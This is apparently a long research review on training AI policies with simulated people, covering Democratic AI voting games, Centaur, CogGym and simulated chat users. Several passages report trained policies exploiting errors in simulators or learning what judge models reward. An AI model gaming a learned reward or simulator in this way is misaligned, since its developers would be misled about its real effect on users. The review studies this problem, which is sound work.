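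R is a player's total payout under a rule, divided by the coins the player receives each round. A player who receives 2 coins a round and would get 30 coins under rule A and 28 under rule B has an R of 15 for A and 14 for B, and an 80 per cent chance of voting for A. The richest player would need a difference of ten coins to reach the same probability. Koster and colleagues chose this ratio because it had predicted people's votes best in pilot studies. It is a crude predictor, though, and according to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the absolute number of coins also predicted people's votes in two of the contests against standard rules.

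The learned rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It did not use information from earlier rounds, so the researchers could plot its response to any set of contributions.

### How people voted

In the main test, 2,508 people played one game under the trained rule and another under a standard rule, in varying order. They had to learn from experience how each rule worked. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. The trained rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule.

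The table shows the trained rule's percentage of the vote at each level of inequality, calculated from the counts in the preprint. (For the liberal egalitarian contest, these counts give 53.8 per cent overall, slightly less than the published figure.) The last column shows the virtual players' prediction for that contest.

| Coins for each of the other three | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian, predicted |
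|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 51.9 |

The trained rule had no advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups, where the others had 2 or 4 coins, and won 47.4 per cent of the votes there. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted a narrow win at every level of inequality, but the rule lost in the most unequal groups and won clearly in the equal ones. The simulations were therefore better at predicting which rule would win overall than by how much.

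Koster and colleagues also compared the trained rule with human judgement. They recruited 61 former players as referees, had them practise on virtual players for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups where everyone except the richest player had 4 coins, 62.4 per cent of players preferred the trained rule to the human referee. The referees were more reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and they rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing generously. The referees had practised on only three full games, so the result does not show whether the rule would beat experts.

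### Imitated players against rational ones

If people learn to maximize their earnings, a developer could train the rule on a theory of their behavior instead of collecting data. To test this, Koster and colleagues built "rational players". Each has a level of generosity, g, and contributes a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−g)) of its coins. After every round, g shifts in the direction that would increase the player's own earnings, calculated from the exact redistribution rule and assuming that the other players' contributions stay the same. Each player's initial generosity and learning speed are drawn at random.

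The researchers trained a second rule on these players and changed nothing else. The rational players voted by the same formula as the imitated ones, to keep the comparison fair to them. The theory therefore determined only how the virtual players played, while how they voted was still based on human data.

A new group of 736 people played under both rules, and 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on imitated players. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the other rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes, and neglected the richest. With real people, this soon led the richest player to stop contributing, and the group as a whole earned significantly less than under the rule trained on imitated players.

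Training on rational players would favour this strategy if the simulated rich player kept contributing for too little in return. It would also favour it if that player withdrew even under a more generous rule, since neglecting the player would then not reduce contributions. It isn't clear which happened, but either way the rule was exploiting an error in the human model.

The rule trained on imitated players clearly beat the rational-player rule only under moderate inequality, winning 66.7 per cent of the votes when the other players had 6 coins and 64.5 per cent when they had 8. It won 55.4 per cent when they had 2 coins and 51.4 per cent when they had 4. With about 150 votes in each condition, neither of these last two figures is clearly different from an even split.

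When all four players had 10 coins, the two rules did about equally well, with 47.9 per cent voting for the one trained on imitated players. The theory was good enough here because the players' interests coincided. If a rule returns money in proportion to contributions, contributing everything is best for each player and for the group. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same group, notes that people quickly learn to do this. The theory needs to predict only this end point, which both people and rational players reach by pursuing money.

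Under unequal endowments, a rule can win votes by shifting money from one player to the other three. How far it can go depends on how quickly a real person who is losing out will withdraw. Self-interest alone doesn't determine that speed, so the researchers had to choose the rational players' learning rates, partly so that play would settle within ten rounds. The players trained to imitate people instead learned when to withdraw using records of people doing so.

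A simple theory of players can still work when they are unequal. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule entirely on simulated players who had unequal endowments and learned to increase their own earnings. The reward was the players' total earnings instead of their votes. In a test with 236 human groups, in which the richest player had two to three times as much as the others, the rule produced higher total earnings than four simple alternatives. However, the researchers had to discard 39 per cent of the responses because participants dropped out, which leaves a large gap in the evidence.

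The choice of reward may explain the different outcome. Driving out the player with the most to invest doesn't help a rule rewarded for high total earnings, so the rule is less likely to rely on a mistaken prediction of when that player will leave. Whether a theory is accurate enough for training therefore depends on the reward as well as the task.

### Refitting the human model between rounds

Virtual players that imitate people learn from behaviour under existing rules, but training searches for a new rule, to which people may react differently. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because finding a good rule requires a good model of people, but fitting that model requires data from people playing under that rule.

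Koster and colleagues got around this by collecting data repeatedly. They built their final virtual players partly from games played under earlier versions of the trained rule, so the data included some evidence of how people respond to such rules. Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their network to games in which nobody was steering the players.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, built their method around this refitting. They began with a random rule for the same investment game. In each of seven rounds, new groups played two games under the current rule and voted for the one they preferred. The two games differed only by chance, but the votes showed which outcomes people liked. The researchers then refitted the virtual players to all the data so far and improved the rule by having it compete with copies of itself for the virtual players' votes. They kept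 training short in every round but the last so the rule would not move too far from the conditions in which the virtual players had been fitted.

Virtual players from earlier rounds predicted later groups' contributions less well. On fourth-round data, the second-round model's error was about 23 per cent higher than the fourth-round model's, and the third-round model's was about 14 per cent higher. Balaguer and colleagues take this as evidence that people's behaviour changed along with the rule. But the fourth-round model had also trained on those same games and on more data overall, which explains part of the gap.

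The method produced a similar rule with about a quarter as many games and cost about $40,000 in total. The new rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same share as in the original study, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is close to a replication, though the same group ran it using the same game.

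Refitting also brings back some of the risk that human models are meant to avoid, because people are subject to unfinished rules while the researchers collect data. That risk matters little in a game for small sums. For more serious uses, Balaguer and colleagues suggest restricting the possible rules in advance, for example by starting from one trained in simulation.

### Managing a shared pool

The group's next study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a game in which a bad decision can do lasting damage. A manager distributes money from a pool of 200 units among four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent before it re-enters the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and the game ends early if it is empty.

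This time the virtual players served only as partners. The policy's reward was the total amount they kept over the whole game, which the program could calculate without modeling anyone's opinion.

The researchers tested the trained manager with 40 human groups over 40 rounds. Its players kept about 150 per cent more than those under the best simple rule, which allocated money in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round. That rule permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, and no game under it ended with all four players still playing. The trained manager usually excluded such players for only one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. It also divided money more equally when the pool was full. Simulations with the virtual players had closely predicted these results.

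This made it possible to write a much simpler rule. A fraction w of the pool is divided equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, with

w = (pool/200)^22.

This formula divides only about 10 per cent of the pool equally when the pool holds 180 units, but 57 per cent when it holds 195. The 2024 preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, reports that people did about as well under the formula as under the trained manager. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted this, although the virtual players' training data included no games played under the formula.

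The researchers then refitted the virtual players using 453 more groups and trained a new manager to increase the total that players kept. In a test with 80 groups for each method, players kept more under the new manager than under the formula, but the money was less evenly distributed. Players still preferred the formula, which they found fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

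The new manager's effect on behaviour lasted as players gained experience. When other groups played three games in a row, the amount they kept rose from the first game to the third under the new manager and fell under the proportional rule.

### Majority vote as a target

Training on votes means researchers don't have to decide what people ought to want, but it gives a majority power over everyone else. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding minority protections to the reward. They consider the danger less acute in their game, where the poorer players are the majority.

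The richest player also had a protection that many minorities lack, because any player who received too little could stop contributing. In a survey after the vote, the best predictor of people's choices was which rule they thought would leave them personally better off. Training a policy to win such votes does little to make it treat a minority well unless the majority needs that minority's cooperation. Similarly, the bargaining agent offered an even split only because the responder could refuse.

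In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They argue that democracy also requires leadership, organisations and debate, and that people may change their preferences as they deliberate. An article in Communications of the ACM repeats the criticism in a discussion of AI systems that mediate debates.

Koster and colleagues describe their work as a way to develop proposals, with elected people still deciding what to adopt, which partly answers this objection. But the point about deliberation also applies to the human model. The virtual players voted by a fixed formula based on their payouts, so no argument could have changed their votes. The human players didn't debate the rules before voting either, so the experiment can't show whether the trained rule would have remained popular if they had.

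## Centaur and the attempt at one model for many tasks

Koster and colleagues' virtual players can play only the investment game. Classical psychological models are just as narrow, because each takes in only the information relevant to its own task. Prospect theory uses prizes and probabilities, so it can't predict how someone will learn a list of German words. Bayesian knowledge tracing can't predict how much someone will value a gamble, because it uses a record of right and wrong answers. A developer with a new application therefore has to find or build another model, and often collect data for it too.

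Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to remove this limit with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

### Turning experiments into text

The researchers took experiments with publicly available data and transcribed each participant's whole session by hand. The transcript of a session with two slot machines, for example, starts with the instructions and then lists, line by line, which machine the participant chose and how many points it gave. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in gambles, memory tests, categorisation, planning and several other kinds of task.

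They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. A language model normally learns to predict every word of its training text. Here only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so Centaur learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters write instructions. The original parameters stayed fixed. Where a layer used to compute XW from its input X, it now computes

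XW + αXL₁L₂.

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, and α scales their effect. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. All the added matrices together amount to 0.15 per cent of the model's size, and training took about five days on one data-centre chip.

### Predicting new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, the model received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and gave a probability to each possible response. They compared it with Llama and with 14 established models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to what people did, converted from its average score.

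| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

In the familiar experiments, Centaur did better than the task-specific model in all but one case. Psych-101 included a planning task in which participants travelled to planets by spaceship, but not the magic-carpet version used to test a new cover story. It also included games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Psych-101 had no experiments on logical reasoning, and the task-specific models had nothing to transfer, so that row has no comparison. Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

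The third row shows that a narrow model can predict poorly after a small change to the task. The task-specific model, with parameters fitted to a game with two machines, gave people's choices among three machines a typical probability of 38 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because each task-specific model used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in its prompt. Psychologists usually fit such task-specific models to each participant, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. On the large gambling dataset choices13k, Centaur exceeded the estimated limit that randomness in people's choices sets on prediction, which Binz and colleagues attribute to its use of context. A person simulated to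 train an AI has no real earlier choices for the model to draw on.

### Predicting one choice and producing a whole session

A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice and still be a poor stand-in for that person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays more often for the first 50 trials, and the right one pays more often after that. The person picks left 55 times, notices the change and picks right for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, missing only the switch. If the same rule plays the game itself, starting on the left, it picks left all 100 times, because it now repeats its own last choice instead of the person's.

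A policy trained only with a simulated person needs a model that can generate a whole series of choices without real human choices to draw on. The model bases each choice on its own earlier ones, so any unrealistic choice becomes part of the history that shapes the next. In the Minecraft study, the network that best predicted people's single actions did much worse than people when it had to build a house on its own.

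Binz and colleagues tested Centaur in this way on three tasks. One was the horizon task, which starts with four instructed choices between two slot machines, followed by one or six free choices. People with six choices left explore more, since they have time to use what they learn. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and the two explored to a similar degree. In a planning task, separate runs of Centaur also reproduced the range of strategies found among participants, rather than only the average one.

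Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Their simulated players did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do, and their choices did not improve in the same way over the six trials. Both results could be right, because a player can explore about as much as people overall without exploring more when more choices remain. The equivalence test for earnings was also lenient, because it allowed a difference of three points, slightly more than the standard deviation among participants.

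In a second test, the better slot machine changed halfway through, as in the example above. Centaur predicted recorded choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The recorded choices came from a simulated learner, so this test does not directly measure how much Centaur differs from people. Still, people switch within several trials of such a change. If a simulated player never switches, a policy that steers choices could easily keep it on one option, and the policy's score would be a poor measure of its effect on volunteers.

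The remaining evaluation used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better and produced more humanlike ones.

### Which criticisms matter for training

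Much of the dispute over Centaur is about whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur is not a theory of the mind because it proposes no mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) objects that successful prediction is not explanation. *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "ascription fallacy" to infer that a system works like the human mind because its output is humanlike. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and leave the theory itself to future research.

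A developer who wants feedback for a policy can largely set this dispute aside, because the feedback source has to respond like a person but doesn't have to think like one. It must do so in the situations that training steers the policy toward. Centaur's lack of a mechanism matters there because a mechanism rules out some responses even where nobody has collected data. Orr and colleagues note that no serious theory of memory would let memories become easier to recall over time, whereas Centaur could learn that pattern if it were in the training data.

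In simple tests, Centaur has behaved in ways that a theory of memory would rule out. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a 2025 news story from Science, reports that Bowers's team got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. A tutor trained on a simulated student with such a memory would have little incentive to schedule revision. The team also got Centaur to give a reaction time of one millisecond.

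Another criticism concerns what Centaur does with its instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of the session.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.

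With either of the first two changes, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the task-specific models on all four tasks. When only the choices were left, it did so on two of them. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not really understand the tasks.

The order to answer J is a weaker test than it may seem, because the text still showed the participant pressing other keys. A good model should have predicted that this participant would keep ignoring the order. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text, so it does use the instructions to some extent. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the broader programme "is not refuted", but that the study had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's creators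 did not respond to Live Science's questions.

The result is still a reason for caution in training, because many policies act through words, and a policy can't learn what to say from a simulated person whose responses depend mainly on their previous ones. Policies that act through timing or appearance face a related problem. Centaur receives a written description of coloured shapes that participants saw on a screen, and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written version.

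Da Pelo and colleagues also found that, on the planning task with the spaceships, other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy when given a description of the task, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Before choosing Centaur for its specialised training, a developer should therefore check whether an ordinary language model with a good description would do as well.

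Orr and colleagues recommend using Centaur for prediction where errors do little harm, or where conditions are stable and the model doesn't have to extrapolate. When Centaur is used to train a policy, its errors may do little harm, but the training tends to make conditions unstable or require Centaur to extrapolate.

### A search for theories, but no trained policy

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a policy trained on Centaur or on a similar model of behaviour across many experiments. The closest work is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), which used Centaur to search for psychological theories and then tested them on human data. The team includes researchers who helped create Centaur and one who worked on Namazova and colleagues' critique.

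The theories concerned how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each, some more reliable than others. The search began with two simple theories. Under "take the best", people decide by the most reliable rating on which the products differ. Under "tallying", they pick the product that is better on more ratings. In each of 25 cycles, language-model agents designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, and had Centaur play the participants. The agents then rewrote the theory that fitted Centaur's choices less well.

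On ten experiments with people, the two final theories' predictions of how many would choose each product were typically off by 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the starting theories. Theories from the same kind of search with human participants were off by about 13 points, but that search had used these same ten experiments. Although the starting theories were easy to beat, since both ignore how much the ratings differ, some of what the search learned entirely from Centaur did carry over to people.

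Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur's behaviour differs from people's in some ways. They reply to the critics that this kind of search can tolerate such errors, because the simulator has to be right only about the differences that separate one theory from another. They also say their task suited Centaur because it closely resembled one in Psych-101, the participants never learned whether a choice was good, and each choice was independent of the last.

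Training a policy usually offers none of these advantages. The simulated person has to react to what the policy does, each reaction affects the next, and the policy may create situations far from any recorded experiment. Jagadish and colleagues advise switching to human participants when experiments depart from the simulator's training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which also proposes Centaur as a source of simulated behaviour, calls for continual calibration against new human data.

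Computing time is another obstacle. The search took roughly 24 hours on one powerful chip and used about 120,000 simulated choices. At that speed, a single training run of 900,000 steps, the most that Dezfouli and colleagues used for their choice-steering policy, would take about 180 hours. Simulating many players at once would shorten this considerably, but a small fitted network would still need far less computation.

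### How closely language models match human judgements

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, tested more broadly how humanlike current language models are. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments test everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what someone wants or whether a stack of blocks will fall. Many of these questions have no correct answer, so they measured the models' agreement with people instead of accuracy.

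The main measure is R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly across the questions and 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the researchers also split the human participants into two halves and correlated the halves' answers, correcting for the smaller size of each group.

| Format of the experiment | Best model | People with people |
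|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Noise in the original studies does not explain the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the average R² with the original human answers was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap also does not seem to arise because models reason better than people. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people got 79 per cent right and Gemini 73 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Gemini matched people better where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

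Larger models agreed with people more. Among open models of the same size, newer ones agreed with people no more than older ones on text or images, and only slightly more on video. Agreement also rose much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be a correspondingly better model of people.

These results are most relevant to the judge role. Agreement varied widely even between experiments in the same paper, so a good score on one kind of moral judgement is weak evidence of a good score on another. CogGym offers almost no evidence yet about the partner role, because it can't run repeated games or tasks in which each step depends on the participant's last response.

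It does reveal one problem for anyone who wants to simulate a varied group of people. When the researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers hardly varied. To compare the spread of opinion, they had to ask each model to state how people's answers would be distributed. For text experiments, the best model's stated distributions differed from the human ones about twice as much as two halves of the human participants differed from each other. A developer who simulates a thousand users by running one model a thousand times may therefore train a policy on something much closer to a single user.

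## Chat assistants trained on simulated users

CogGym tests language models on single judgements, but a chat assistant has to deal with someone who reads its reply and writes back. Researchers usually give an assistant practice at this by having a second language model play the user. Engineers were training dialogue systems on simulated users by the late 1990s, before today's language models existed.

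### From rules to role-play

The first simulators picked the user's next move from a table of probabilities, using only the system's last move, as Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) recount in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. These simulated customers had no goal, so they might ask for one film and then confirm a booking for another. Later "agenda-based" simulators gave the user a goal and a stack of things still to say. Li and colleagues built one for booking cinema tickets, writing its rules by hand and taking its goals from 280 recorded dialogues. A goal listed what the user already knew, such as the film and the number of people, and what they wanted to find out. At the end of the dialogue, the simulator checked whether the system had booked the right tickets.

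They considered hand-written rules safe for training a system but slow to write. A simulator learned from data would be easier to adapt to a new subject, but they warned that a system could learn the simulator's "loopholes", which would make the system's success rate "misleadingly high". They were describing model exploitation before language models could simulate a user.

Hand-written rules can't cover open-ended chat. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to choose among replies proposed by 22 programs, for a 2017 competition in which Amazon's Alexa users talked to experimental systems. The simulated user predicted the type of the next message, such as a greeting or a request, along with its mood and whether it was generic. It then drew a matching moment from recorded conversations instead of writing new text.

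About 3,000 users took part in three live tests of this policy. In the first, users rated it 3.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.74 to 2.86 for five other policies. The next two tests compared it with a policy that had learned directly from the recorded conversations, without a simulator. It scored lower in the second test (2.92 to 3.06) and slightly higher in the third (3.06 to 3.03), so its early lead did not last.

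A modern language model can write the user's messages. The usual method is to prompt it to role-play a user with a certain goal, which requires no human data. The alternative is to fine-tune a model to imitate the users in recorded chats. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that UserLM, an early model of this type, reused 384,000 conversations.

### An experiment that changed only the simulator

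Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared the two methods by the assistants they produce. They trained several copies of one small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and varied nothing except the simulated user. Training repeats three steps:

1. A language model summarises what a real user wanted from a conversation in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models. The summary might be "rewrite a text concisely".
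2. The simulator receives this summary and writes the user's messages. The assistant replies without having seen the summary. The conversation ends when the simulator stops it or after five messages from each side.
3. Two other language models receive the summary and the whole conversation, and each gives the assistant a score from 0 to 10. The average is the reward for reinforcement learning.

The simulator therefore only supplies the user's side of the conversation, and the two scoring models evaluate the assistant. Suh and colleagues tried four main simulators, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players, prompted to act as a human user. The plain role-player had only that prompt, another began with a real user's opening message, and the third had a persona, such as someone impatient who expects fast answers. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth simulator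 on the users' messages in WildChat, so they gave it no instructions to act human.

They then recruited 283 people, who each chose something to write, such as a blog post about taking up a new language. Two unnamed assistants answered side by side for at least five turns. At every turn the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

The assistant trained on the plain role-player won 50.6 per cent of these comparisons against the untrained assistant, so it showed no detectable improvement. The one trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent against the assistant trained on the role-player. Each pairing received at least 450 choices from at least 90 people, with a margin of error of about four points. Participants often called the replies of the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator personal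 and attentive to context, though some found them too long. They tended to describe the other assistant's replies as thorough but stiff.

A larger automated test, WildBench, covered the other simulators. It consists of 1,024 real conversations with the last reply removed. The assistant writes that reply, and language models not used in the training check it against about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant, people | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Requirements met, WildBench |
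|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening message | not tested | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | not tested | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 58.1% | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Personas and real opening messages helped, but the fine-tuned simulator still produced the best assistant. That assistant's lead over the one trained with the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not significant in mathematics or programming. This makes sense, since whether a calculation is right depends little on how the user behaves.

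WildBench probably overstates the fine-tuned simulator's advantage. Its conversations were not in the training data, but they come from the same service and the same sort of user. The advantage was smaller in the live study, which avoids this problem. However, the live study included only the weakest of the three role-players, so no human test has shown that fine-tuning beats role-play with personas. The study also did not include an assistant trained on recorded conversations without a simulator, the kind of rival that matched Serban and colleagues' policy.

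### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in results when they gave the persona prompts to two newer, more capable models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0 and 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent with the original role-player. The researchers suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a user. This fits CogGym's finding that models' agreement with people rises much more slowly than their general ability.

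Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Nearly all the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger fine-tuned models also predicted real users' messages better, so the extra capacity made them better at imitating people.

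### Assistants with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained on, a check similar to the one *Robust Evaluation Matrix* recommends for tutoring policies. One of these simulators was trained on WildChat conversations from a different period, with different assistants. The table shows the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained on.

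| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Plain role-player | Role-player with personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the plain role-player would see almost no difference between the assistants in the second and last columns, which score 88.5 and 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulators, their scores differ by about ten points. In a related comparison, the gap between an assistant trained on a role-player and one trained on the fine-tuned simulator grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer. That simulator leaves out information and asks ambiguous follow-up questions, which an assistant trained with a cooperative partner has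 rarely encountered.

Suh and colleagues suggest that such cross-tests could be a practical substitute for human trials. The table supports this only in part. It ranks the assistants correctly, but it also shows the assistant trained with the plain role-player scoring 12 points higher than the untrained one when tested with a fine-tuned user, while people noticed no improvement. This is probably because the scores came from the judges used in training. An assistant that has learned what those judges reward will score well with any simulated user. To expose errors in the judge as well as the simulated user, a developer has to change both.

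### How closely simulators resemble people

Researchers can also compare a simulator's behaviour with people's directly, without training an assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. In each task, a customer wants something from an airline or a shop, such as a changed flight, and the agent has to follow company policy and update a database. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer, covering all 165 tasks with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same role with the same agent.

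They summarise the likeness in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour: style of communication, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification, and reactions when something goes wrong. For each measured habit, the score is

2 × min(M, H)/(M + H) × 100,

where M is how common the habit is in the model and H how common it is in people. For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3/64.3 × 100 = 48. The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures whether the simulator rates the agent as people do.

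Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7 on the index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The language models were too polite and wordy, and gave too much information at once. A simulated customer might supply a full name, email address, order number and date in one message where a real one would write something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." The models also complained less when the agent made mistakes. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6 per cent with people.

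Language models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness higher than people did by 55 per cent of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18 per cent, though it rated task completion slightly lower. The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks the final state of the database, was no better at capturing customers' opinions. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of them may have been mistaken, since customers can't see the database, but training on either the model's ratings or the automatic reward would not teach a policy what customers think of it.

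In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on the same 115 shopping tasks with different models playing the customer. Its success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent depending on the model. That nine-point difference is large enough to make one agent look better than an equally good one tested with a different simulated customer.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. They chose tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with simulated customers to those it always did, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent. The agent's success rate was 50.6 per cent with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among the Black speakers aged 55 and over, it was 33.4 per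 cent.

The calibration error, the average gap between success with people and with simulated customers across the six levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. These figures probably overstate the errors somewhat, because the hardest tasks were those the agent failed in all five simulated attempts, and it would have completed some of them with more attempts. But this does not explain the difference between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

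Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5 per cent with people. Human customers more often caused the failure, for instance by misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. An agent trained on simulated customers would therefore get too little practice at noticing and repairing a customer's mistakes.

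Prompting has had mixed success in correcting these habits. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the calibration error for some of the worst-served groups by telling the simulated customer to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why a poor likeness may train a better assistant

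These results seem to conflict with the finding that fine-tuned simulators train better assistants. Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned to simulate users or to sound human, and all four scored poorly. UserLM-8B, which learned from WildChat users' messages, scored 62.0, lower than 11 of the 12 general-purpose models in the main results. Suh and colleagues trained their better assistant with a different simulator, built by the same method from the same collection of chats. A later comparison by Gul and colleagues, described below, found that the two simulators stray from their instructions about equally often, so Suh and colleagues' simulator would probably have scored poorly too.

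| Part of the index | UserLM-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 30.8 | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information per message | 50.8 | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 56.8 | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 80.0 | 87.6 | 93.5 |
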